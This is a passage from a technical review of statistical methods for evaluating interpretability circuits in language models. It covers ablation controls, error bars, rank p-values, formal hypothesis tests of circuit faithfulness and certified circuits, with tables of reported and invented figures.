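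They did this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, with two search methods that use gradients to estimate each component's importance: edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). They also searched for circuits made of single neurons.

| Circuit made of | Search method | Consistency (median) | Necessity | Specificity gap, zeros written in | Specificity gap, means written in |
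|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent but barely specific, while the neuron circuits were specific but hardly consistent. Mean ablation widened the specificity gaps somewhat and changed average necessity by at most 0.05.

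Much of the lack of specificity comes from the MLP layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the average EAP-IG circuit contained 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers, depending on the task. Circuits for different tasks therefore had nearly the same components, and in the Gemma models the circuits for Boolean logic and the indirect-object task were identical. Removing almost every MLP layer would be very unlikely to harm only one task.

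This also weakens the necessity figures. A control with the same mix of components needs as many MLP layers outside the circuit as inside it, but these circuits leave only two to six, or none in the case of Llama-3.2-3B's addition circuit, which contains all 28. Ablating the control therefore can't have removed as much MLP computation as ablating the circuit, which probably inflates necessity under EAP-IG. The RelP circuits in the two Gemma models leave enough MLP layers for a match, and their average necessity was only 0.11 and 0.08, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 for EAP-IG. The two methods also find different circuits, so the control may not explain the whole gap.

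The result doesn't directly apply to Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, which contains only attention heads, but tasks can share heads too. Li and Subramani cite Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The two tasks might use the same algorithm, or the model might need these heads for almost everything. Only ablations on unrelated tasks can distinguish between these explanations.

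To look for task-specific parts within the circuits, Li and Subramani took pairs of tasks and ablated the components that both tasks used, then separately those that only one used. They included only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. For every task except addition, ablating the shared components did the most damage, and ablating the exclusive ones harmed other tasks about as much as the task that used them. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so at least one task does have specific components at this level.

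The indirect-object task was an exception among the neuron circuits, because ablating its circuit left accuracy unchanged. A related experiment in Gemma 2 2B may explain why. Li and Subramani built circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each activation with a few active features. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across indirect-object prompts also left accuracy at 100%. But ablating the most important features for each individual prompt lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name vary from prompt to prompt. A circuit built from recurring features can therefore leave out the features that solve the task.

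Overlap between circuits is only an indirect sign of shared function. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for formal tasks, which test grammar and similar knowledge of language, with circuits for functional tasks such as reasoning. The formal circuits overlapped little with the functional ones, but they didn't overlap especially strongly with one another either. The two groups did separate when the paper tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. This test of sufficiency across tasks can detect circuits that do similar work with different components.

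In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence for specificity. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they ablated the top 0.1% of neurons by replacing their activations with those from an altered prompt, then tested the model on all the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

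| Neurons ablated | Average drop in the same domain | Average drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These are double dissociations between whole domains, and Han and colleagues got similar results when they replaced activations with zeros or means. Tasks in a domain share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to topics such as people or physical objects without doing any reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning, which suggests that vocabulary alone doesn't produce the finer divisions. The 25.9% excludes the task used to select the neurons, so ablating neurons chosen for one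 task also did substantial damage to others in its domain. The neurons are therefore specific to a domain rather than to a single behaviour.

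## Standard deviations for the control and for the main result

Researchers compare a circuit with a control by looking at the gap between two averages, which means little unless we know how much each average could have differed by chance. They usually show this variation with a "±" figure, such as 40.6 ± 6.8. The meaning of the second number depends on what they repeated to get it.

### What can vary

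| What varies | What stays fixed | Claim that the spread bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The model, the circuit and the ablation method | The effect holds for prompts of this kind, beyond those tested |
| Resampled replacement values | The model, the circuit and the prompts | The effect doesn't depend on which activations the experimenter happened to write in |
| Random control sets | The model, the prompts and the ablation method | The circuit matters more than other sets of components |
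| Discovery data | The model and the search method | The search reliably finds components that matter |
| Retrained models | The architecture, the training data and the search method | The result holds for models trained this way, beyond one set of weights |

A small spread in one row gives no information about the spread in the others. Testing on ten thousand prompts can measure the effect of one circuit in one model very precisely without showing whether a retrained model would give the same result.

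*Borrowed Geometry* shows how much an ablation result can vary between training runs. Its first result came from one agent trained on top of a frozen Gemma 4 31B, where ablating the head under study did 3.2 times as much damage as ablating a control head. Over five training runs, the ratio averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to 3.20, so the first run was the most favourable of the five. Ablating the head did more damage than ablating the control in every run, so the direction of the effect was more consistent than its size.

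When researchers retrain the language model itself, the circuit may form in different heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small model six times to recall a code word from earlier in the text. In one of the models, ablating four first-layer heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. In another, the search picked four heads in the last two layers. Ablating the heads at those same positions in the first model had almost no effect. To measure how much the result varies across retrained models, researchers therefore have to search for the circuit again in each one.

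The spread from resampled replacement values is the easiest to reduce. If an experimenter tries K replacement values on each of n prompts and averages them, then

variance of the mean effect = (V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance between prompts and W is the variance between replacement values on the same prompt. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this formula for models that answer each test question several times. If W is twice V, four replacement values per prompt halve the variance, but no number of them can cut it by more than two-thirds. After that, only more prompts help.

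### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

For n values x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the three usual measures are

standard deviation: s = √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

standard error: SE = s / √n

95% confidence interval: x̄ ± 1.96 × SE

The standard deviation describes how much individual values differ, while the standard error describes how precisely the data estimate the mean, as Habibzadeh (2025) explains in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*. More data shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation. The standard deviation formula divides by n − 1 because it measures deviations from the sample's own mean. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* points out that the mean and all the other values determine the last one, so only n − 1 values are independent.

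Suppose ablating five heads lowers the logit difference by 3.0 on average over 200 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.71. A researcher could truthfully report 3.0 ± 0.71 (standard deviation), 3.0 ± 0.05 (standard error) or 3.0 ± 0.10 (95% interval). A reader can't tell which of these the ± figure is unless the researcher labels it.

The multiplier of 1.96 is too small when n is small, because a few values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, the mean plus or minus one standard error is a 68% confidence interval in large samples but only a 58% interval when n is 3. For a 95% interval, the t distribution gives multipliers of 4.30 for three values, 2.78 for five and 2.09 for twenty. Using the larger multiplier matters most for controls, since many studies draw only a few.

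The formulas also assume independent values, and prompts built from templates may not give independent values. Suppose an experimenter tests 100 prompts from each of the 15 indirect-object templates, and the drop has a standard deviation of 1.0. The plain formula gives a standard error of 0.026. But if the drop were the same for every prompt from a given template, the experiment would contain only 15 independent observations, and the standard error would be 0.26.

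Most real cases lie between these extremes. Evan Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for the correlation within groups:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts from the same template. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, this correction tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines for language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

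### Comparing prompt by prompt

An ablation experiment runs the same prompts through the intact and the ablated model, so the two results can be compared prompt by prompt. Here are four invented prompts.

| Prompt | Intact model | Circuit ablated | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Second | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Third | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Fourth | 2.5 | −1.1 | 3.6 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
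| Standard error | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.36 |

If we treat the first two columns as separate samples, the standard error of the difference between their means is √(0.79² + 1.03²) = 1.30. With so few prompts, the 95% interval for the drop is about 3.0 ± 3.2, which includes zero. If we use a paired analysis, calculating the drop for each prompt first, the standard error is 0.36 and the interval is 3.0 ± 1.1, which excludes zero.

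Pairing works because the prompts on which the intact model does well also tend to be the ones on which the ablated model does best. If r is the correlation between the two columns, then

SE²(paired) = SE²(intact) + SE²(ablated) − 2r × SE(intact) × SE(ablated)

Here r is 0.96, so the last term removes most of the variance. Evan Miller recommends pairing even for two unrelated models, because they usually do badly on some of the same questions. The reason for pairing is stronger with an ablation, because it leaves most of the model unchanged. The experimenter should also ablate the control sets on the same prompts as the circuit and subtract the results prompt by prompt.

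### Why the two error bars usually differ

A proposed circuit is one fixed set of components, so the uncertainty about its effect comes mainly from variation between prompts. Repeating the search on resampled data would give a second spread, but it would measure how much the search's results vary. The control represents all the other sets the experimenter could have drawn, so the spread between random sets matters most for it.

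Huang reports that the selected heads in GPT-2 small have an average effect on copying of 0.412 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.353 to 0.474. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average each time. For the layer-matched control, the middle 90% of the random sets had effects between 0.001 and 0.098. This range shows how much the effect varies between individual random sets, so it isn't a confidence interval.

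Confusing the two kinds of range can reverse a conclusion. In one of Kadir and Sonntag's steering tests, the chosen heads scored 0.173, with a 95% interval of 0.130 to 0.216 over 400 questions. The mean of 20 layer-matched random sets was −0.086, with a 95% interval of −0.176 to 0.003. Two of those 20 sets steered the model at least as well as the chosen heads, even though the intervals are far apart.

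This can happen because the control's interval describes the mean of the random sets, which 20 draws estimate fairly precisely. The individual sets had a standard deviation of about 0.19, more than four times the standard error of their mean. The chosen heads therefore beat the average random set but were not unusual among random sets. Showing that a circuit is special requires comparing it with the individual sets, so the control row should give a standard deviation or percentiles over draws, with or without an interval for the mean.

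### What a single control draw can hide

Xu used one random control set per condition in most of *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, then checked three of these controls by drawing eight more random sets for each. The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each contained a token A followed by a token B and ended with A again, so the correct prediction was B.

The percentages below are the model's accuracy after Xu ablated random heads, not the drop in accuracy. Accuracy is the share of sequences for which B was the model's top prediction. Every draw used the same sequences and took the same number of heads from each layer, so the spread comes only from which heads Xu ablated.

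| Model | Intact model | First draw | Mean of eight more | Standard deviation | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 points | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 points | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 points | 3.85–15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, ablating the first random draw of heads made the model about nine times as accurate. Xu tried ablating some of the suspect heads separately, and leaving them out of the ablated set, but could not find a consistent cause. Ablating the 11 heads that Xu had identified as the circuit brought accuracy to 0%. The gap between control and circuit is 36.05 points with the first draw, 8.02 with the mean of the other eight, and 0.65 with the lowest. The first draw greatly exaggerates how special the circuit is, while the lowest would understate it. Ablating the heads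 in the lowest draw removed 84% of the model's accuracy, which makes them look almost as necessary as the circuit.

An error bar over prompts would not have revealed the problem. The standard error of an accuracy p on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.07 points for the first draw and gives a 95% interval of about 34 to 38%. That interval is a precise estimate for one unusual set of heads, and the accuracies from the eight other draws all fell outside it.

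Given the mean and the two extremes of the eight draws, dividing by n − 1 can't yield a standard deviation below 8.4 points. Xu's figure is lower, so Xu must have divided by n. Dividing by n − 1 gives 8.8 points and a 95% interval for the mean of roughly 1 to 15%. That interval includes the intact model's 4.05%, so even the eight draws leave it unclear whether ablating random heads raises accuracy on average. Adding the first draw to the other eight raises the mean to 11.1% and the standard deviation to 12.4 points. The distribution is then so skewed that one standard deviation below the mean is a negative accuracy, so it would be better to list the draws or give percentiles.

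In OLMo 1B, the first draw was typical and the standard deviation was only 0.40 points, partly because accuracy was so low to begin with (1.00% is 20 sequences out of 2,000). Ablating the circuit left OLMo 1B at 0.05%, about 1.1 points below the control's mean, while the gap in Pythia 1B was 8 points. Pythia's gap is less than one standard deviation of its control, whereas OLMo's is 2.7 standard deviations, and even the lowest OLMo draw was well above the circuit's result. A control's mean therefore needs to be reported with its standard deviation, because the means alone make the Pythia result look far stronger.

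Xu recommends at least five draws when the control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one draw adequate when the effect is small. Stopping after one draw is risky, because a small effect in one draw doesn't show that the spread is small. If the first Pythia draw had happened to leave accuracy near 4%, Xu would have stopped there under this rule. Further draws also take little compute, since each needs only another run over the same prompts.

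A control chosen by hand can mislead in the same way. In *Borrowed Geometry*, ablating the control head lowered the agent's success rate by 16.7 points, compared with 53.3 for the head under study, a ratio of 3.2. But the control ranked only 23rd for damage among the 32 heads in its layer. The average drop for a head in that layer was 25.9 points, and using that average as the control reduces the ratio to 2.1. Three other heads did more damage than the one under study.

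### What the two figures for Llama-3.1-8B cover

Ablating the five heads selected in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K accuracy by 40.6 ± 6.8 points, from 78.5% in the intact model. Ablating five random heads lowered it by 5.99 ± 5.82 points. The paper describes both "±" figures as standard deviations, so the two look directly comparable.

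The 6.8 comes from repeating the search for heads. The paper describes it in one place as the spread over three random seeds and in another as the spread over four samples of the data. Each search used only 100 problems and could return a different set of five heads, which the researchers then tested on the full dataset. Single runs of the search reported elsewhere in the paper gave drops of 48.4 and 34.1 points. So the 6.8 mainly shows how reliably the method finds important heads, and isn't an error bar over prompts for one fixed set of heads.

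The 5.82 is presumably the spread between random sets, but the paper doesn't give the number of draws. The 95% interval for the control's mean would be −6.0 ± 14.5 with three draws and −6.0 ± 2.7 with 20. The column heading, "% Drop", could also mean a percentage of the intact accuracy, although the paper's other tables use percentage points.

The main conclusion still holds, because the gap of 34.6 points is almost six times the control's standard deviation. The selected heads clearly matter more than typical random ones. But the paper's own results suggest that the control has a long tail that a mean and standard deviation can easily miss. Two "universal" heads in the model's second layer each removed about 77 points of GSM8K accuracy when ablated alone. The model has 1,024 heads, so about 1% of random five-head sets would contain at least one of these two, and ablating such a set would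 probably reduce accuracy more than ablating the selected heads. A few random draws would usually include no such sets, while 1,000 would include about ten.

The researchers removed universal heads from the search results because these heads affect many tasks. A fair control could exclude them too, provided the researchers disclose this.

### How small a rank p-value can be

A researcher can avoid assumptions about the shape of the control's distribution by ranking the circuit among the random sets. If b of R control draws have an effect at least as large as the circuit's, the p-value is

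p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

If the circuit were another random set, it would be equally likely to take any of the R + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(R + 1), so this is the smallest p-value the test can give.

| Control draws | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 250 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

Huang's p = 0.001 is the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws, so it means only that no draw matched the selected heads. With five draws, p can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if none of them matches.

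Testing several circuits makes the limit stricter. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads and used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of 12 p-values by 12. With 20 draws per set, the lowest possible corrected value would have been 0.57, so they drew 250 controls for each of the two strongest sets. This brought the corrected value down to 12/251, or 0.048.

A rank also doesn't measure distance, because a circuit that barely beats every draw gets the same p-value as one that beats them all by a wide margin. Some researchers therefore divide the gap between the circuit and the control's mean by the control's standard deviation. The result can be misleading with few draws. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) compared groups of heads in OLMo 1B with five random sets each.

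| Text | Increase in loss, proposed heads | Increase in loss, random sets | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 |
| Synthetic | 1.85 | 0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 |

Xu warns that the figure of 36.4 doesn't indicate the strongest effect, because loss increased more on the synthetic text. The figure is so high because the five random sets happened to have very similar effects. Five values also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. Even if the draws are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be nearly three times as large, which would reduce 36.4 to about 13. That would still be a clear result, but the exact number is unreliable.

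### A results table with both spreads

The table below continues the invented example of "The keys to the cabinet". The researchers fixed the five circuit heads in advance, then tested them and 250 layer-matched random sets on the same 200 held-out prompts, using mean ablation throughout. The intact model's logit difference is 4.0.

| Heads ablated | Mean drop in logit difference | 95% confidence interval over 200 prompts | 5th–95th percentile over 250 random sets |
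|---|---|---|---|
| Five circuit heads (one fixed set) | 3.0 | 2.9 to 3.1 | Not applicable |
| Five layer-matched heads (mean of 250 sets) | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.45 | −0.2 to 1.3 |
| Circuit minus control, paired by prompt | 2.6 | 2.5 to 2.7 | Not applicable |

No random set matched the circuit's drop, and the largest drop from any of them was 1.9 (rank p = 1/251, or 0.004).

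## Hypothesis tests for a proposed circuit

Ranking a circuit among random sets of components shows whether it stands out, but researchers usually claim more. They may say that the circuit performs as well as the whole model, that the rest of the model can't do the task, or that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) is the fullest attempt so far to test such claims statistically.

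Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the researcher assumes to be true and rejects only if it makes the observed data improbable. Shi and colleagues reject it when that probability, the p-value, is below 5%. They treat a circuit as a set of edges and measure its distance from the model by

d(C) = average over prompts of (s(M) − s(C))²

where s is the task's score on one prompt, such as the logit difference. A lower d means a more faithful circuit.

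| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Reference distribution | What rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40–60% of prompts | How far the observed share is from 50% | Binomial | Circuit and model perform differently |
| Independence | The complement's scores are unrelated to the intact model's | A measure of dependence between the two | The same scores, paired at random | The complement still has task information |
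| Minimality | Removing this edge matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges | Share of irrelevant edges it beats | Edges from random paths added to the circuit | The edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits it beats | Random circuits of a chosen size | The circuit is unusually faithful |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits it beats | Random circuits from the complement or the whole model | Removing the circuit is unusually harmful |

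A circuit passes the sufficiency and partial necessity tests when the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. It passes the other three, which Shi and colleagues call idealized tests, when the researcher fails to reject it.

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails after seven prompts. A circuit that scores 3 above the model on half the prompts and 3 below it on the rest would pass, although it reproduces the model badly.

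The independence test measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect nonlinear as well as linear relationships. Shi and colleagues shuffle the intact model's scores among the prompts many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the real pairing. Independence is an imperfect test of whether the complement is unable to do the task. A complement that scored exactly 3 on every prompt would do the task well, but its scores would still be independent of the model's. The scores could also be related for an irrelevant reason, for instance because the model and the complement both favour common names.

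### Random circuits as a reference distribution

Shi and colleagues build random circuits from complete paths, because randomly chosen edges rarely connect the input to the output. Each path is a random walk that starts at the input, follows randomly chosen edges to later components and ends at the logits. They add walks until the circuit has enough edges.

Random walks don't sample all circuits evenly. If each step is equally likely to lead to any later component, half of the walks in GPT-2 small pass through the last MLP layer, but only about one in 150 passes through any given first-layer head. Small random circuits therefore rarely include the early heads that a task may need.

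For the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues draw 100 random circuits and count how many are less faithful than the candidate. If the candidate had exactly a 90% chance of beating each random circuit, the count would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 3. The chance of beating at least 95 would be 5.8%, and at least 96 would be 2.4%. The candidate must therefore beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% level.

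The test against the 90% quantile differs from the rank p-value, for which the null hypothesis is that the circuit is another random draw. A candidate that beats all 100 random circuits has a rank p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. Its p-value in the quantile test is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. With fewer than 29 random circuits, even a candidate that beats them all cannot pass the quantile test.

Failing the test with 100 draws is weak evidence against a circuit, because the test has low power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real difference. A candidate that truly beats 95% of random circuits has only a 44% chance of passing, because it must beat at least 96 of the 100 drawn. With 1,000 draws, the same candidate would pass almost every time.

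Larger random circuits also make the test harder. Random circuits as small as the candidate are easy to beat. On a subject-verb agreement task in five Pythia models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that random circuits with the same number of edges as the candidate scored at most 0.004 out of a possible 1. Shi and colleagues therefore also used larger random circuits. The indirect-object circuit and the greater-than circuit, which compares years, were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model.

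That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit with 90% of the edges may still lack essential ones. If it included each edge independently with 90% probability, it would contain all of ten essential edges 35% of the time, but all of 50 only 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues account for this by estimating how often a random circuit contains the entire candidate. If the candidate is the mechanism, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about that often. They found that the two probabilities were broadly similar.

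### Inflated circuits and multiple testing

To decide whether an edge is unnecessary, a researcher needs to know how much removing an unnecessary edge changes the score. Nobody knows in advance which edges are unnecessary, so Shi and colleagues create some by adding one random path to the circuit, giving an "inflated" circuit. They then remove one of the new edges and record the average absolute change in score. They repeat this 10,000 times for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits and 1,000 times for the others. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score more than removing the added edge did in significantly fewer than 90% of the repetitions.

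The method assumes that the added random paths are irrelevant. If the circuit is incomplete, some of these paths may restore a missing part of the mechanism. Removing their edges would then cause large changes, making genuine edges look less important by comparison.

Testing every edge also creates a problem of numbers. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the standard calculation: if all the null hypotheses are true, the chance of at least one false rejection in m independent tests at the 5% level is

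1 − 0.95ᵐ

If each test has a 5% chance of a false rejection, the chance of at least one is 64% for 20 independent tests and more than 99% for 100. Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false rejection at 5% or below. In a circuit with 50 edges, each test then has a significance level of 0.1%. An edge that beats 880 of 1,000 reference edges has a p-value of about 0.02, so it would count as unnecessary in a single test but not after the correction.

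Correcting for multiple tests makes the circuit harder to reject, whereas corrections usually make it harder for researchers to confirm their hypothesis. A researcher who mainly wants to prune the circuit could use a less strict method, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses this procedure across its five models. In one analysis of agreement, only Pythia-410m showed a significant difference between groups of inputs, and that difference was just 0.020, so an effect can survive correction and still be small.

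### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models and two that the Tracr compiler had written into a model's weights. The caption of their results table defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but their text and p-values show that it marks a pass. The table below follows the text.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts on which the circuit outscores the model |
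|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass | None (always equal) |
| Tracr: reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass | None (always equal) |
| Induction (two-layer model) | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Python documentation (four-layer model) | Fail | Fail | Pass | 10% |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |

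The compiled circuits are a useful check, because a test that failed them would be faulty. But they don't validate the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues note that it can't be applied to them, because their scores are identical to the model's and neither ever outscores the other. Counting wins anyway would give 0% and fail a perfect circuit.

The documentation circuit may not have passed the minimality test. The main text counts it as minimal, but the appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of the documentation circuit's edges differed significantly from the reference edges.

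Shi and colleagues also removed edges cumulatively from the two circuits in GPT-2 small, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' minimality result, because they removed whole heads and could disable other heads that did the same job before removing each one.

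Both circuits failed all three idealized tests, which is evidence against the claim that either is the exact and complete mechanism. The much weaker claim that each contains important parts is still plausible, because both passed the sufficiency test against very large random circuits and the indirect-object circuit keeps most of the model's logit difference.

### When removing the whole model does less harm

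All four discovered circuits passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits came from the complement. When the random circuits came from the whole model, the documentation circuit failed and the other three passed. Shi and colleagues also enlarged the random circuits and found that, oddly, removing the complete model did less damage than removing the candidate circuit on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks.

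This happened when they replaced activations with those from a prompt whose key tokens they had swapped for similar ones. They changed "Mary" and "John" to unrelated names, and the starting year in the greater-than prompts to one ending in 01. With zero ablation, the oddity disappeared, and removing the candidate looked less and less exceptional as the random circuits grew.

A likely explanation is that token swapping supplies a complete alternative signal. Removing every edge is then the same as running the model on the swapped prompt. If the swapped names are unrelated, little in that prompt favours "Mary" or "John", so the logit difference should be near zero. If only the circuit's edges carry swapped activations, the rest of the model still processes the original names, and the mixed activations may produce a higher logit for the wrong one.

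| Run (invented figures) | Logit difference | Squared distance from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.5 | 0 |
| Every edge replaced | 0 | 12.25 |
| Only the circuit's edges replaced | −0.5 | 16 |

The greater-than task allows a similar effect. A swapped prompt about a war that began in 1701 still leads the model to favour later years, many of which are also correct for a war that began in 1741. Replacing everything can therefore preserve some correct behaviour, while replacing only the circuit produces conflicting signals. Shi and colleagues conclude more generally that the damage from a removal is sensitive to dataset artefacts and can't establish a circuit's quality by itself.

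The anomaly weakens two of the passes on partial necessity. If removing everything does less damage than removing the candidate, the amount of damage no longer indicates how much of the mechanism was removed. Beating random circuits still shows that replacing these edges is unusually harmful, but not that the circuit supplies most of the behaviour. The induction circuit's pass doesn't have this problem, because its test used zeros as the replacement value. Researchers who claim necessity from token swapping should repeat the test with another replacement value and report the fully ablated model's score alongside the circuit's.

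### What a retained null hypothesis means

A circuit passes the idealized tests unless the data provide enough evidence against it, so a researcher could improve a circuit's results by collecting less data. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 25% of prompts, when the permitted range is 40–60%. With 100 prompts, the p-value is about 0.001 and the circuit fails, but with 20 prompts, the p-value is 0.13 and the same circuit passes.

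Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests fail to reject a false null hypothesis (a Type II error). The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.669, but its dataset has only 40 sequences of text, so the test may have had too little power to detect a real dependence.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a similar limit in an earlier method for evaluating hypotheses about networks. That method isn't guaranteed to reject a false or incomplete hypothesis. The equivalence test has a simple fix, which is to make the null hypothesis that the true share of wins lies outside 40–60%. The circuit then passes only if the test rejects that hypothesis. The table compares the two versions at the 5% significance level.

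| Prompts | Observed shares that pass the original test | Observed shares that pass the reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20–80% | None |
| 100 | 32–68% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | About 38–62% | About 43–57% |

Both ranges approach 40–60% as the data grows, but with little data the original version is too lenient and the reversed version is too strict. A pass on the reversed version is informative because a researcher can't get one with a small sample.

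Large samples cause the opposite problem. The null hypothesis in the independence test is that there is no dependence at all, so with enough prompts even a trivial amount will lead to rejection. This may have happened with the greater-than circuit, which was rejected with a p-value of 0.000 even though its HSIC was 0.000 to three decimal places. The induction circuit passed with an HSIC of 0.001. These HSIC values aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks use different scores, but the p-values clearly don't rank the circuits by how much dependence remains. A tolerance like the one in the equivalence test would help, as would reporting how well the complement performs the task.

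### Comparison with untrained networks

Comparing a circuit with random circuits from the trained model does not rule out the possibility that the search itself produced the circuit's advantage. A search examines many edges and keeps the best, so its result might beat random circuits even in a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore proposes running the same method on copies of the network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon.

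The result is a rank p-value computed from randomised networks instead of random control sets. Adding one to both counts in its formula controls the false positive rate. The shuffling test of Shi and colleagues omits this step, so its p-value of 0.000 means only that no shuffle exceeded the observed value.

Changing the reference distribution can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested whether a simple classifier could read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model. The classifier did much better than guessing at every layer, but it didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. This experiment didn't involve circuits, but the same comparison would work for a circuit search, with faithfulness to each network as the statistic.

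No choice of null hypothesis solves the problem of several circuits fitting equally well. If two separate circuits both reproduce the behaviour, each can outperform every random circuit and every randomised network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than an arbitrary one.

### Proofs about circuits

A test on sampled prompts can miss inputs on which the circuit and the model differ. For small image classifiers, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that the two outputs stay within a chosen tolerance for every input in a region around the original images. They join the circuit and the model into one network with a shared input, then run software that proves properties of neural networks.

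One study compared certified circuits with circuits from an ordinary search that checked only sampled inputs. It measured robustness as the share of circuits that stay within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Images | Sampled: average size | Sampled: robustness | Certified: average size | Certified: robustness | Certified: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 seconds |
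| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 612 seconds |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 180 seconds |

The ordinary search took less than a second in each case. Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against a continuous range of replacement values. Circuits found using zeros or means as the replacement values were robust across that range only 33–63% of the time. A circuit can therefore pass with one replacement value and fail with a nearby one, and testing a single value would miss this.

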